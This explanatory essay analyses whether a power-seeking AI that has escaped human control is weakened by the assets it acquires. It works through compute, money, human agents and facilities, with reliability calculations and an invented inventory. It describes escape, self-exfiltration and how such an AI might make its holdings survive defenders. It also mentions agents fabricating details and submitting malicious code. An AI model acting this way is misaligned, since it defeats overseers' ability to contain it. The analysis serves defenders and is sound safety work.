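# Whether an AI's acquired assets expose it to its opponents

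## Why holding power differs from striking once

A power-seeking AI is an AI system outside human control that gathers resources and influence to pursue its own ends. To act on a large scale, it would need computers to run on, money, people who act for it, and physical facilities such as data centres or laboratories. A holding is any such asset that the AI controls and relies on over time. The defenders are the people, firms and states trying to stop the AI, together with the tools they use. They are still called defenders when they attack, as police would be if they seized the AI's servers.

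Much thinking about attack and defence starts from the idea that the attacker has an advantage because it can try as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once, while the defender must stop every attempt. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a survey of the arguments on both sides, lists this among nine reasons that writers on cyber conflict have given for an offensive advantage. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm unless it reveals the attacker's techniques or infrastructure. But a single successful campaign usually has to get past firewalls, antivirus software and anomaly detection, and a slip at any stage can end it. If the same asymmetry applies to AI, people must stop every takeover attempt, and the AI needs only one to succeed.

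That picture describes taking something, rather than keeping it. A burglar needs one good night to steal a painting, but then has to keep it from the police, the owner and other thieves every night afterward. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of success each month, whatever happened in earlier months. Over three years, it has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. If it then runs the same monthly risk of losing something it can neither replace nor do without, the same calculation gives it about a 16% chance of still having that thing after three years.

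An AI that acquired holdings would also give its opponents several of the attacker's usual advantages. Lohn's list of these includes the freedom to choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose, and opponents going after the AI's holdings would have that freedom. They would not gain other advantages on the list. Bureaucracy slows whichever side works through governments and large companies, and that would still be the human side. The targets of ordinary cyberattacks are easy to find because they usually have to offer services to somebody, but some of an AI's holdings might not have to, so they could be harder to find.

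### Weakest-link and best-shot contests

Economists call the two positions weakest-link and best-shot, after Hirshleifer's paper on public goods, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). The members of a community provide these goods for common use. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets the smallest amount that any member provides, and under a best-shot rule it gets the largest.

The same idea applies to conflict. In a weakest-link contest, one side must keep every point safe, because losing any one means losing the whole. A family going on holiday, for example, must lock every door and window, because a burglar can get in through any one they forget. In a best-shot contest, one success anywhere is enough. If four people are looking for lost car keys, only one of them has to find the keys, even if the other three search badly.

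Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied contests like the one between the family and the burglar, in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage on each, and sometimes it does best to give up without a fight. The argument from exposure, in its purest form, treats a power-seeking AI as the defender and each new holding as a new front, so that growth makes the AI weaker.

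The argument that holding assets exposes an AI to its opponents depends on the assumption that the AI loses everything when it loses one thing. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian gives the example of a city protected by walls. If a single wall surrounds the city, its safety may depend on the height of the wall at its lowest point. If there are several walls, its safety may depend only on the highest one. Extending the single wall with a low stretch therefore makes the city less safe, while adding a second, complete wall does no harm even if that wall is a poor one. Similarly, an analyst learns very little about an AI's exposure by counting its assets, and needs to know whether losing one would cause the AI to lose the others. Varian adds that many systems mix these cases, and a collection of computers, bank accounts, employees and buildings would surely be a mixture too.

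### Surviving, operating at scale, ruling

The burden of defence also depends on what the AI is trying to keep. Writers on AI takeover can conflate three aims, and an argument that works against one may fail against another.

To survive in the narrow sense, the AI needs only one copy of itself to continue to exist. The reversal doesn't apply to this aim, because the defenders face the weakest-link contest: they would have to find every copy to end the AI. But a copy that sits on a disk and never runs can't do much. Defenders may be content with containment, which means stopping the AI from operating freely, even if some copies remain.

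Operating at scale requires much more than striking once. The AI needs running computers, electricity, a way to pay for both, and probably people to sign documents and move equipment. It can replace one asset with another of the same kind, such as a lost server with a rented one, but it can't run on money without computers. It also needs all of this for as long as the plan takes. A three-year plan means three years of paying bills and dealing with suppliers, and each transaction gives someone outside the AI's control a reason to look at it.

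An AI that wanted to rule against opposition would have to do all that and also make unwilling people obey. Its opponents would know that somebody was ruling them, even if they didn't know who, and it would have to keep ruling them indefinitely. The exposure argument is strongest for this aim. Even so, ruling isn't a strict weakest-link contest. Many governments survive assassinations, general strikes and the loss of towns. A ruler also acquires police, courts and tax revenue, which it can use against people who would otherwise take its holdings away.

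Showing that an AI could not rule securely does not settle whether it could survive, and the ease of copying software is no evidence that an AI could govern a country. For most purposes, the middle case, operating at scale, matters most to defenders, because an AI that can't do that is unlikely to get as far as ruling.

### Clausewitz and the advancing army

Keeping what one has taken was difficult long before computers. The Prussian general Clausewitz argued in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, that every attack must lead to a defence. An advancing army has to stop and rest, and while it rests it is defending. It also depends on the territory behind it to survive, and the troops at the front can't always protect that territory.

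An attacking army's burdens grow as it advances. It must leave a force at least twice the size of the garrison in front of each enemy fortress near its supply line, and put troops in large towns and at stations along the roads. The flanks of the supply line grow longer, and the enemy can expect to gain something from even a small raid on them. Replacements have further to travel. The danger may also prompt other states to help the victim. In most campaigns, the attacker eventually reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point of the attack, where it has just enough strength left to hold on and wait for peace. An army that advances past this point commonly suffers a reaction much more violent than its own attack.

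Clausewitz thought defence was the stronger form of war, but he argued that an attacker who switches to defending conquered land does not get its full advantage. In his account, defence draws its strength from the use of the ground, a theatre of war prepared beforehand, the support of the people, and the benefit of waiting for the other side to move. On conquered land, the army keeps only the use of the ground in full. It generally has no prepared theatre, the people are hostile, and an enemy who has just lost a province is less inclined to do nothing.

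An AI occupying somebody else's computers would be in a similar position to Clausewitz's invader. As Lohn points out, a network's owners decide its connections, firewalls and access permissions, and they can watch almost anything that happens on it without needing to hide. The AI would be defending a network that its opponents had designed. An AI with its own data centre and a willing staff would have some of the advantages the invader lacks, which is one reason to ask how an AI acquired each asset as well as what the asset is.

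Clausewitz thought that an advance usually erodes the attacker's superiority, but not always. Garrisons and a long supply line drain the attacker's strength, but he may also take over the enemy's provinces and live off them, and the enemy may lose allies or lose heart. The enemy may also collapse before the attacker's superiority runs out. Clausewitz noted that an attacker's men, above all, had to come from his own country, but an AI's equivalent of soldiers is further copies of itself, which it could run on captured machines. Perhaps an AI would not weaken in the way Napoleon's army did in 1812, at least until it ran short of hardware.

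His chapter on convoys also shows that exposed assets are not necessarily lost. A supply convoy is a weakest-link target, since it can stretch for miles behind a small escort and an attack on one part stops the whole. Yet convoys were usually safer than they looked, because raiders feared retaliation from the enemy's main army. When Frederick the Great retreated through Bohemia in 1758 with 4,000 wagons, half his army was strung out to cover them, and the Austrian commanders held back for fear of the other half. Earlier in the same campaign, however, raiders easily captured one of his convoys at Domstädtel while the siege of Olmütz was tying down his forces. A power-seeking AI might likewise keep holdings it could not guard if defenders feared its response.

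### The intruder's dilemma

A similar reversal occurs in computer security. The familiar defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organisation. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) contrasted this with the intruder's dilemma, which is that the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding. The probability of discovery rises as the intrusion spreads to more systems.

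The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma aren't quite equal, because one success can give the intruder control of the organisation, while one detection only lets the defender respond, and that response may go badly or miss half of what the intruder has done. Bejtlich also acknowledged that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which is often outside its control because other people own the machines. The intruder may even have the better view. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran offensive cyber operations at the US National Security Agency, on how his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

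A month later, a follow-up post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), discussed the view that some intruders are too crafty for anyone to detect. Bejtlich thought this view defeatist, because intruders generally can't hide perfectly forever. He granted that an intruder who stays for less time and takes less data is harder to catch, but noted that both limits help the defence. A power-seeking AI faces the same trade-off between survival and power, because doing less would lower its chance of discovery but also limit what it could achieve.

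Lohn argues that an intruder who wants to persist inside a target, rather than strike once, may have to succeed many times, because defenders may repeatedly discover and expel it. Each new attempt risks discovery, which may let defenders trace the attack to its source and disrupt the infrastructure behind it. The intruder is also limited in the computing it can use, since running work on the victim's computers or exchanging data with a machine elsewhere may raise an alarm. A network's owner can easily scan a gigabyte of software for weaknesses, but an intruder risks detection whether it scans the software in place or sends it elsewhere. This limit applies only on systems the defenders control, so it would not affect an AI looking for flaws in public code on its own hardware.

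Lohn finds cyber conflict too varied for a single answer to whether AI will favour offence or defence. The same caution applies when an AI's holdings include people and buildings as well as networks. An analyst has to work from the particular AI and its holdings, and the questions are best taken in this order because the later ones depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. What does the AI hold, and who else can reach it? A landlord, a bank or a cloud provider may be able to cut off a holding without any fight.
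2. Which losses would be fatal, and to which aim? Losing a data centre might end a large plan and leave the AI's survival untouched.
3. How would defenders find the holdings, and how often would one find lead them to others?
4. What would redundancy (more copies of a holding than the AI needs at one time) and dispersal (spreading holdings over places, owners and jurisdictions) buy the AI, and what would they cost it?
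5. Would the AI lose holdings faster than it could replace them?
6. Could the defenders act on what they found, and do it before a quick, decisive strike had spared the AI the trouble of holding anything against them?

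## List what the AI holds and who else can reach it

An inventory needs to list each holding and the outsiders who could switch it off, take it away or refuse to serve it. It should also record what the AI uses the holding for, what would stop without it, and how long replacing it would take.

### The five survival dependencies

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes close to providing such a list. He considers what governments should do once an AI is operating outside human control, and looks for things they could shut down. He names five kinds of infrastructure as an advanced AI's "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He claims that an AI needs all five to function at global scale, but that some of them are enough on their own for it to survive in one town or region.

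The claim fits the difference between surviving and operating at scale. A server in a building with its own generator could keep one copy of an AI running until the fuel ran out, without robots, factories or a connection to anything else. An AI that ran millions of copies around the world would need factories to replace worn-out chips and a way to carry the new chips to its data centres. But "enough on their own" can't be quite right, because a data centre needs electricity. A small working combination of assets, such as a server and a generator, is enough locally.

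Robots are the one item on the list that an AI might not need. An AI that could hire people to carry, repair and build things would not need robots for that work, as long as people were willing to do it. The list also omits money and human agents, which an AI would use to get access to infrastructure it doesn't own, so a defender can't use the list as it stands.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) consider a much smaller AI and ask how outsiders might detect it after it has escaped its developer. They describe what it would need soon after escaping: computing power, network access, a way to pay, and storage for copies of its memory and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In their example, an agent copies itself from a laboratory to outside cloud servers, then pays for more servers with rewards for finding software bugs. Their definition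 of a power-seeking agent also covers labour, energy and physical infrastructure, but their detailed profile includes no factories or robots. They had no confirmed case to study, so they built the profile from published research and 14 interviews.

The two lists describe an AI at different sizes. The newly escaped agent depends mainly on a few companies that sell computing, any of which could close its account. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window, when a highly capable system has become independent but still relies on computers and networks that defenders can identify, with no spares to fall back on. The worldwide AI has to worry about far more people and firms, though by then some of them may also depend on it.

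### Compute

An AI needs computers to run at all, and more of them to run more copies or think longer about a problem. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that a frontier AI system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. That is one or two ordinary AI servers, so an AI needs very little hardware to survive, though it might need a great deal to carry out a large plan.

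Who can reach the compute depends on how the AI gets it. If the AI reasons by sending questions to a commercial model over the internet, the program that sends them can run on a laptop, but the model provider records every step and can close the account. The provider can also change or withdraw the model, which would alter or remove part of the AI's own ability to reason. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a small number of cloud providers handle the world's frontier-level reasoning, so an AI that lost its accounts with all of them would have few alternatives.

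If the AI instead runs its own weights on rented servers, nobody can withdraw the model, but the cloud company can still turn off the machines. If it runs on hardware that it controls, there is no cloud company to cut it off and no regular bill for computing. But the inventory then includes whoever bought and installed the servers, the landlord of the building they are in, and the electricity supplier.

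An AI might also use computers without paying for them. It could break into other people's machines, which their owners can wipe, or misuse computing that an employer had given it for other work. Bollinger and colleagues devote a separate scenario to the second possibility, in which a defence ministry gives an AI control of its supply chains and the AI gradually makes decisions that the ministry never intended. The ministry could in principle withdraw the AI's access at any time, but its own procedures have come to rely on the system, and overriding it would disrupt operations. An inventory should record that an outsider like the ministry can reach the holding, and note that doing so would disrupt the outsider's own work.

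For an AI that pays, running costs are low at first. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens (the word fragments language models write in) a day, at a cost of about $75. Ten thousand such agents would cost $750,000 a day, or about $274 million a year. The estimate leaves out the tokens the agents read, so the real bill would be higher.

Losing compute stops whatever is running on it but leaves stored copies elsewhere untouched. If the AI loses the network, its copies may keep running but be unable to coordinate, move money or instruct anyone. Rented compute is quick to replace if the AI has another account and a way to pay. Bollinger and colleagues think an AI might acquire resources in hours, where a human campaign would take weeks or months. Servers the AI owns would take longer to replace, since somebody has to order, deliver and install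 them.

### Money

The AI uses money to pay for everything else in the inventory, but if its accounts were frozen, it could operate as usual until its next bill was due.

Outsiders can easily reach ordinary money. People generally have to hold and move it through banks, which can watch transactions, stop them or freeze the account, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains. American banks must also identify their customers. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin works without a bank. Many computers hold copies of its ledger, and in general nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment.

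Outsiders regain some control when the owner wants to buy something that sellers don't price in cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels list where this happens. An exchange that swaps coins for dollars can refuse a customer. A company that runs a custodial wallet controls the coins in it because the company keeps the secret keys that move them. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars or another currency, can often block or confiscate them. These controls are incomplete, and criminals launder a lot of money despite them.

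Without a bank, there is also nobody to correct a mistake. Marino and Juels describe an AI agent, Lobstar Wilde, that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped commands into its instructions. An inventory of who can reach an AI's money should therefore include thieves, and perhaps the AI itself, since it can send the money away by mistake.

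The theft from Bybit, a large exchange, is the best-documented test of how far outsiders can reach stolen cryptocurrency. Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack* reports that on 21 February 2025, hackers who had broken into one of Bybit's suppliers changed the destination of a transfer, so the exchange sent them its own coins. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed North Korean hackers, listed about fifty addresses that had held the coins, and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from them. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven governments, puts the loss at $1.4 billion rather than $1.5 billion.

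Investigators could trace most of the money for weeks, but Bybit recovered little of it. On 21 April, two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6% was still traceable, 27.6% had "gone dark", and exchanges and other firms had frozen 3.8% (ForkLog, 2025). In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more. By the company's own figures, that is about 5% of the $1.5 billion in total. By then, Bybit had also won a US court order forbidding the holders of identified coins to move them.

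An AI that pays $750,000 a day for ten thousand agents could run them for about five and a half years on $1.5 billion. Losing 5% of that money would shorten this by about 100 days.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* predicts that far less than the stolen $1.5 billion will reach North Korea's government. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, North Korea relies on its own nationals abroad and on foreign helpers in countries including China, Russia, Cambodia and Argentina to turn the coins into ordinary money, and it has used at least fifteen Chinese banks. Defenders can act against those people even when they can't reach the coins. The US Treasury sanctioned eight individuals and two organisations for laundering North Korean funds, and German and Swiss authorities acted against two laundering services, according to Bybit's account in Gulf News.

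It's hard to say whether an AI would do better or worse than North Korea. It would have no embassies, and no territory where its helpers were safe from arrest. But it might need less cash, because some sellers take cryptocurrency directly. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea has used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and copper.

Defenders seized a larger share after a larger theft from another exchange, Binance. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026) put the loss at $6.3 billion, and Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reported that the FBI had soon seized more than $1.2 billion, or about 19%. The share can therefore exceed 5%, but most of the money was still missing.

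In October 2025, in a case that went much worse for the holder, the US Department of Justice filed a forfeiture complaint for about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. It tied the coins to Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, and accused him of running scam compounds that used forced labour. The company denied the allegations. According to the complaint, Chen had kept the keys himself, so investigators had no exchange or custodian they could compel to hand over the coins. But the government already had the coins when it announced the case, and it didn't explain how it had got them. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

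The Bybit thieves kept their keys, so defenders had to catch the coins one exchange at a time and caught only a twentieth of them. In the Prince Group case, somebody else got control of the keys and took the whole fortune at once, though it was ten times the size of the Bybit theft. An AI's keys would also have to be kept on a computer or with a person, and its money would be only as safe as that computer or person.

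Replacing lost money may be harder for an AI than for its victims. Bybit refilled its reserves with loans from investors, according to Gulf News, and Binance announced that it had replaced everything on the day that the FBI reported its seizure. Lenders knew who Bybit was and expected it to stay in business. An AI in hiding would have to earn or steal the money again. It could succeed, since an agent named Terminal of Truths promoted a joke cryptocurrency until its own holding was worth more than $1 million, as Marino and Juels recount. But an AI in hiding couldn't be sure of replacing the money by the end of the month.

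### Human agents

An AI needs people for tasks that legally or physically require them, such as signing a lease, opening a company bank account or fitting a server into a rack. It may need fewer people than one would think. Bollinger and colleagues describe a research project, CRUX, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store for about $1,000. A human stepped in only once, and the help turned out to be unnecessary. The agent also made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs afterward. But false details are easier to get past an online form than past an official, and some tasks need a person to turn up.

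The police, the tax authorities, family members and other employers can also reach anyone the AI employs. Employees can leave, steal or talk. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a job to an agent who has their own interests and knows more about how the job is going. A restaurant owner who stays at home can't tell whether takings are low because few people came in or because the manager is stealing. The owner can keep records, send someone to watch, or pay the manager according to results, but all of these cost money.

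An illegal organisation that controls its members and money more closely also runs a greater risk of discovery. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro called this the terrorist's dilemma in his 2013 book of that name. The leaders of a terrorist group want its attacks to serve their political aims and its money to fund those attacks. Their followers may be more violent than the leaders would like, or may take the money for themselves. To control them, the leaders need reports, accounts and regular messages, which the police could find. If the leaders loosen control, the group is harder to catch but worse at achieving its political aims.

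Shapiro drew on memoirs, histories of groups in tsarist Russia, Northern Ireland and the Palestinian territories, and internal papers of al-Qaeda in Iraq that American forces had captured. The captured papers are good evidence that leaders thought control was worth the risk, since the leaders kept accounts even during a war. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous record-keeping is, because a group that kept no records would have left none to capture.

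An AI would be able to watch its agents more closely than Shapiro's terrorist leaders can. A terrorist leader has few trusted deputies, and they have other work besides checking receipts. An AI could assign a copy of itself to each employee, to read every message and compare every invoice with the going price. But the messages would still expose it. The employee could remember them or keep them on a phone, and anyone who took the AI's computers could find a complete archive of its instructions. Easy supervision may even increase the exposure by producing more messages, because an employer who can check on people every hour with little effort will probably do it.

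An AI would be worse than an underground group at choosing people and earning their loyalty. Underground groups often recruit friends, relatives and people who have been in prison together, who can vouch for one another. An AI that can't meet anyone has to rely on documents and video calls, and an undercover police officer can supply both. It also can't threaten a dishonest employee in person without hiring someone else to do it, who would need supervising too. The recruits Shapiro describes usually had some sympathy with the cause, but an AI's employees might not know whom they were working for. In that case they would have less to tell the police, but no reason to withhold what they knew.

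Payment by result could solve part of this. Marino and Juels describe smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money automatically when a condition is met. A worker can be confident of getting paid without trusting the employer, which might help an AI attract collaborators. The AI would still have to trust people about physical deliveries, because a program can check that a file has arrived but needs someone to report that a crate has.

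North Korea places IT workers in jobs abroad, often with employers who have never met them. But according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, these workers rely on foreign helpers, including people in Japan, Ukraine and the United States, to get the jobs and send the earnings home. If a state with thousands of people needs local helpers, an AI working at a distance might also struggle without them.

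Bollinger and colleagues note that an AI, unlike a criminal or a spy, has no associates or affiliations for investigators to map. Hiring even one person would reduce that advantage.

Some people who matter to an AI's plans would never work for it. A software maintainer, for example, decides which changes go into a shared program. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, a real maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code. But a maintainer could block any plan that relied on getting code into a shared program, and a list of the AI's assets would not include that person.

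Losing an agent stops the work that needs a person on the spot, and sometimes other work too. An AI could probably replace a courier in days. Someone whose name is on the bank account and the lease would take longer to replace, because the bank and the landlord also have to accept the successor.

### Facilities

When an AI rents its computing, the cloud company is responsible for the building. If the AI had its own data centre, workshop or laboratory, it would have to deal with a landlord, a grid operator, a water company, safety inspectors and the government of the country where the building stood, and it couldn't move the building if any of them became suspicious.

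*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that large data centres are so open to sabotage that no state could protect a bid for dominance through AI. If one state seemed about to build an AI that would give it power over the others, rival governments could disable the project, and the paper lists their options in increasing order of severity. They would first spy on the project. Insiders or hackers could then spoil the training so that the AI turned out disappointing for no obvious reason. If that failed, cyberattacks could disable the chips' cooling or a nearby power station. Missiles would come later, although the authors think they would probably not be necessary.

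Hendrycks and colleagues think building a data centre underground is a poor defence. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, adding several years, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a difficult engineering problem. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, it would be almost impossible to fit them in. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and building underground would not keep out hackers or a disloyal employee.

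Some of this applies more strongly to an AI acting on its own. States hesitate to bomb one another's data centres because the other side might bomb back. An AI might have no way to retaliate, and if its data centre were in a country that opposed it, that country could send the police or have the grid operator cut the power. States resort to sabotage when they can't do either. If the host country protected the data centre, however, the AI's opponents would have to deal with a government, as in the situation Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

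Other parts of their account apply less well to a power-seeking AI. Much of the quiet sabotage they describe works by ruining a long training run, but an AI that was already trained and only wanted to keep running could restart from a stored copy on other machines. They also have in mind projects large enough for a satellite to spot in a desert. A power-seeking AI might instead occupy part of a commercial data centre that also held a hospital's records, and anyone who disabled the cooling would harm the hospital too.

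Hendrycks and colleagues are far less confident about stopping an escaped AI than about stopping a rival's project. In their example, the AI takes over household and factory robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and only afterward builds its own infrastructure. Such an AI wouldn't have to defend its own data centre against people, because it would have attacked them before building one. Until then, it would still need to run on computers that somebody was looking after.

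In March 2026 drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power interruptions and water damage from firefighting. The attacks were part of a war between states and had nothing to do with a rogue AI, but they showed that a commercial data centre is an easy target for a fairly cheap weapon. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, which tenants can do, but the owner of a data centre can't move the building.

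A damaged facility is the slowest of the four kinds of holding to replace. If building underground takes three to five times as long as usual, and that adds several years, then an ordinary large data centre must take about one or two years to build. A rented workshop would be quicker to replace.

### An inventory for an invented AI

Suppose an AI runs 500 copies of itself and wants to spend three years developing delivery robots through a small company it controls. The company's only director is a woman the AI has never met. All the details in this example, including the replacement times, are invented.

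| Holding | What it is for | Outsiders who can reach it | What stops without it | Time to replace | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud servers | Running the 500 copies | Cloud company, courts | Nearly all planning and supervision | 1 day | Bank account |
| One server in the workshop | Running a spare copy | Landlord, grid operator, technicians | Nothing while the cloud servers run | 1 month | Workshop, electricity |
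| Company bank account | Paying every regular bill | Bank, courts | Payments, as they fall due | 6 weeks | Director |
| Cryptocurrency reserve | Emergencies | Exchange, anyone who gets the keys | Nothing at first | 1 year | Keys on the cloud servers, exchange account in the director's name |
| Director | Signing contracts, dealing with the bank | Police, tax authority, other employers | New contracts, access to the bank | 2 months | Salary from the bank account |
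| Four technicians | Building and repairing robots | Police, other employers | Physical work | 3 weeks | Wages from the bank account |
| Leased workshop | Somewhere to build the robots | Landlord, safety inspectors, police | Robot production | 6 months | Director's signature, rent from the bank account |
| Electricity supply | Powering the workshop | Grid operator, supplier | Robot production, the spare copy | 1 month | Workshop, bank account |

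Almost everything in the table depends on the director. A common mistake is to count the eight rows, see two sets of computers and two stores of money, and conclude that the AI is well protected. If the director resigns or the police arrest her, the bank may suspend the account until her replacement has proved their identity. The cloud company, the technicians, the landlord and the electricity supplier then go unpaid. The reserve exists for this sort of emergency, but the exchange account that would turn it into dollars is also in her name.

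An analyst can find such connections by asking what each row needs to keep working next month, then what that needs in turn. Sometimes the dependencies are circular. The director depends on her salary, which comes from an account that only she can operate. The cloud servers hold the keys to the reserve, so if the cloud company closed the AI's account and deleted its data, the AI would lose the money it had set aside to pay for new servers. The spare copy in the workshop would still be running but couldn't pay anyone.

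## Work out which losses would be fatal

After listing an AI's holdings, an analyst has to work out which combinations of them the AI needs. If any one of four holdings would be enough on its own, the AI can survive losing the other three, but if it needs all four, losing any one would be fatal.

### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n

Engineers have the same problem with machines. Parts are in series when the machine needs every one of them, as a torch needs its battery, bulb and switch. They are in parallel when any one is enough, like several keys to the same door. A k-out-of-n arrangement works if at least k of its n parts work. For example, an aircraft that can fly on any two of its three engines is 2-out-of-3. The engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, uses these models as building blocks for more complex systems.

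Suppose each holding has some probability p of lasting through the period that matters. The chance that the AI still has what it needs at the end is then:

- **Series:** p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, the chance that every holding lasts.
- **Parallel:** 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is one minus the chance of losing them all.
- **k-out-of-n:** the chance that exactly k last, plus the chance that exactly k + 1 last, and so on up to n. If every holding has the same p, the chance that exactly y of them last is C(n, y) × pʸ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ, where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y holdings from n.

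In his lecture slides on reliability, *System of Independent Components*, Rausand treats series (k = n) and parallel (k = 1) as the two extremes of the k-out-of-n rule. All these formulas assume that losing one holding doesn't affect the others. Rausand warns that this isn't always realistic, and for an AI a single arrest might remove several holdings.

### A year of striking and a year of holding

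If each attempt has the one-in-twenty chance of success assumed earlier, an AI that tried to steal something every month for a year would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of succeeding at least once.

Suppose an AI has four holdings it can't do without, and a 5% risk of losing each one every month. To get through the year with all four, it has to avoid a loss 48 times. The chance of that is 0.95⁴⁸, or 8.5%. Over a three-year plan, the chance would be about 0.06%.

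A loss is fatal only if the AI can't recover from it before the plan fails. Losing rented servers that it could replace in a day wouldn't be fatal.

The result depends on the 5% monthly risk as much as on the number of holdings. Ordinary companies keep dozens of indispensable things for decades because the monthly risk to each is tiny. At an assumed risk of 0.1% a month, the AI would have a 95% chance of keeping all four holdings for a year. To have an even chance, it would need to reduce the risk to about 1.4% a month. The exposure argument therefore holds only if defenders are actively looking for the AI's holdings and able to take them.

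It also needs the holdings to be in series. The table below uses the same four holdings and assumed 5% monthly risk, but varies how many the AI needs.

| What the AI needs | Chance that it still has enough after a year |
|---|---|
| All four | 8.5% |
| Any three | 38% |
| Any two | 75% |
| Any one | 96% |

Rausand extends this to any length of time by assuming a constant loss rate, λ. One holding lasts until time t with probability e^(−λt), and its average life is 1/λ. In series the rates add, so n equal holdings all last until t with probability e^(−nλt), and the average time to the first loss is 1/(nλ). A k-out-of-n arrangement with no replacements has an average life of (1/λ) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n).

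At an assumed loss rate of 0.05 a month, one holding lasts 20 months on average. Four holdings last 5 months on average if the AI needs all of them (in series) and about 42 months if it needs only one (in parallel). Four copies only about double the average life because defenders can find and take the spares before the AI needs them.

A 2-out-of-3 arrangement is safer than a single holding for a six-month plan but riskier for a two-year plan. Its average life is shorter, at just under 17 months, but after six months it has an 83% chance of still working, compared with 74% for a single holding. The advantage disappears after about 14 months, and after two years the arrangement has a 22% chance of still working, compared with 30% for a single holding. By then the AI has probably lost one of the three holdings and needs both of the others.

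### Ten sites and one sweep

Suppose an AI runs on ten sites, and a sweep by defenders removes each site with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are removed is one in 1,024, so the chance that at least one survives is 99.9%.

If the AI needs six sites to carry out its plans, however, it has only a 38% chance of still having at least six. Most of the time, the sweep would leave the AI running but unable to carry out those plans.

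A second sweep, as thorough as the first and too soon for the AI to rebuild, would leave each site with a one-in-four chance of surviving. At least one site would still survive 94% of the time, but at least six would survive only 2% of the time. The ten sites therefore protect the AI's survival much better than its power, and repeated sweeps widen the gap. Defenders who only wanted to contain the AI might be satisfied with that.

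The result also depends on how many sites the AI needs. An AI whose plan needed only three of the ten sites would still have enough after the first sweep about 95% of the time. An analyst who knows how many sites an AI has, but not how many it needs, can't say much about its power.

### Finding the fatal combinations

Most inventories mix these arrangements. Suppose an AI's company needs its bank account, one of its two data centres, and any two of its three technicians. Assume it has a 10% chance of losing each of these six during the year.

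Engineers analyse such a mixture by looking for minimal cut sets. A cut set is any group of parts whose loss together stops the system, and it is minimal if losing only some of those parts would not stop it. Here the bank account is a cut set by itself, the two data centres together are another, and so are any two of the three technicians.

The company keeps working with probability 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.972, or 86.6%, so the risk of a fatal loss is 13.4%. Most of that risk comes from the bank account. Making the account perfectly safe would cut the risk to 3.8%, while doing the same for both data centres would cut it only to 12.5%. A defender would do best to start with the account, although a data centre looks like the more important target.

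Rausand also gives a shortcut for larger systems: calculate the risk from each cut set and combine the results as if the sets were independent. Here that gives 13.5%, which is slightly too high because each technician belongs to two of the pairs. The overestimate is on the cautious side for the system's owner, but it makes the AI look slightly weaker to a defender than it is.

An analyst needs a separate list of cut sets for each of the AI's aims. In the invented robot company, losing the director could stop production, but defenders would have to get both the rented servers and the workshop server to end the AI.

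### When the opponent chooses the target

The calculations so far treat losses as accidents, such as fires, but the police can look for the building whose loss would harm its owner most.

Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, distinguish random threats from attackers who adapt by switching to unprotected targets. They propose a measure called defensibility, the extra value that a given amount of protection would save divided by the whole system's initial value.

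Suppose an AI has ten equally valuable sites and its opponents can destroy three. The AI protects five sites, and the protection never fails. Opponents who adapt will destroy three of the five unprotected sites, so the protection saves nothing and defensibility is zero. If an accident struck three sites at random instead, the same protection would save 1.5 of them on average, and defensibility would be 0.15. If the AI needed all ten sites, even protecting nine would be useless against opponents who knew which one was unprotected.

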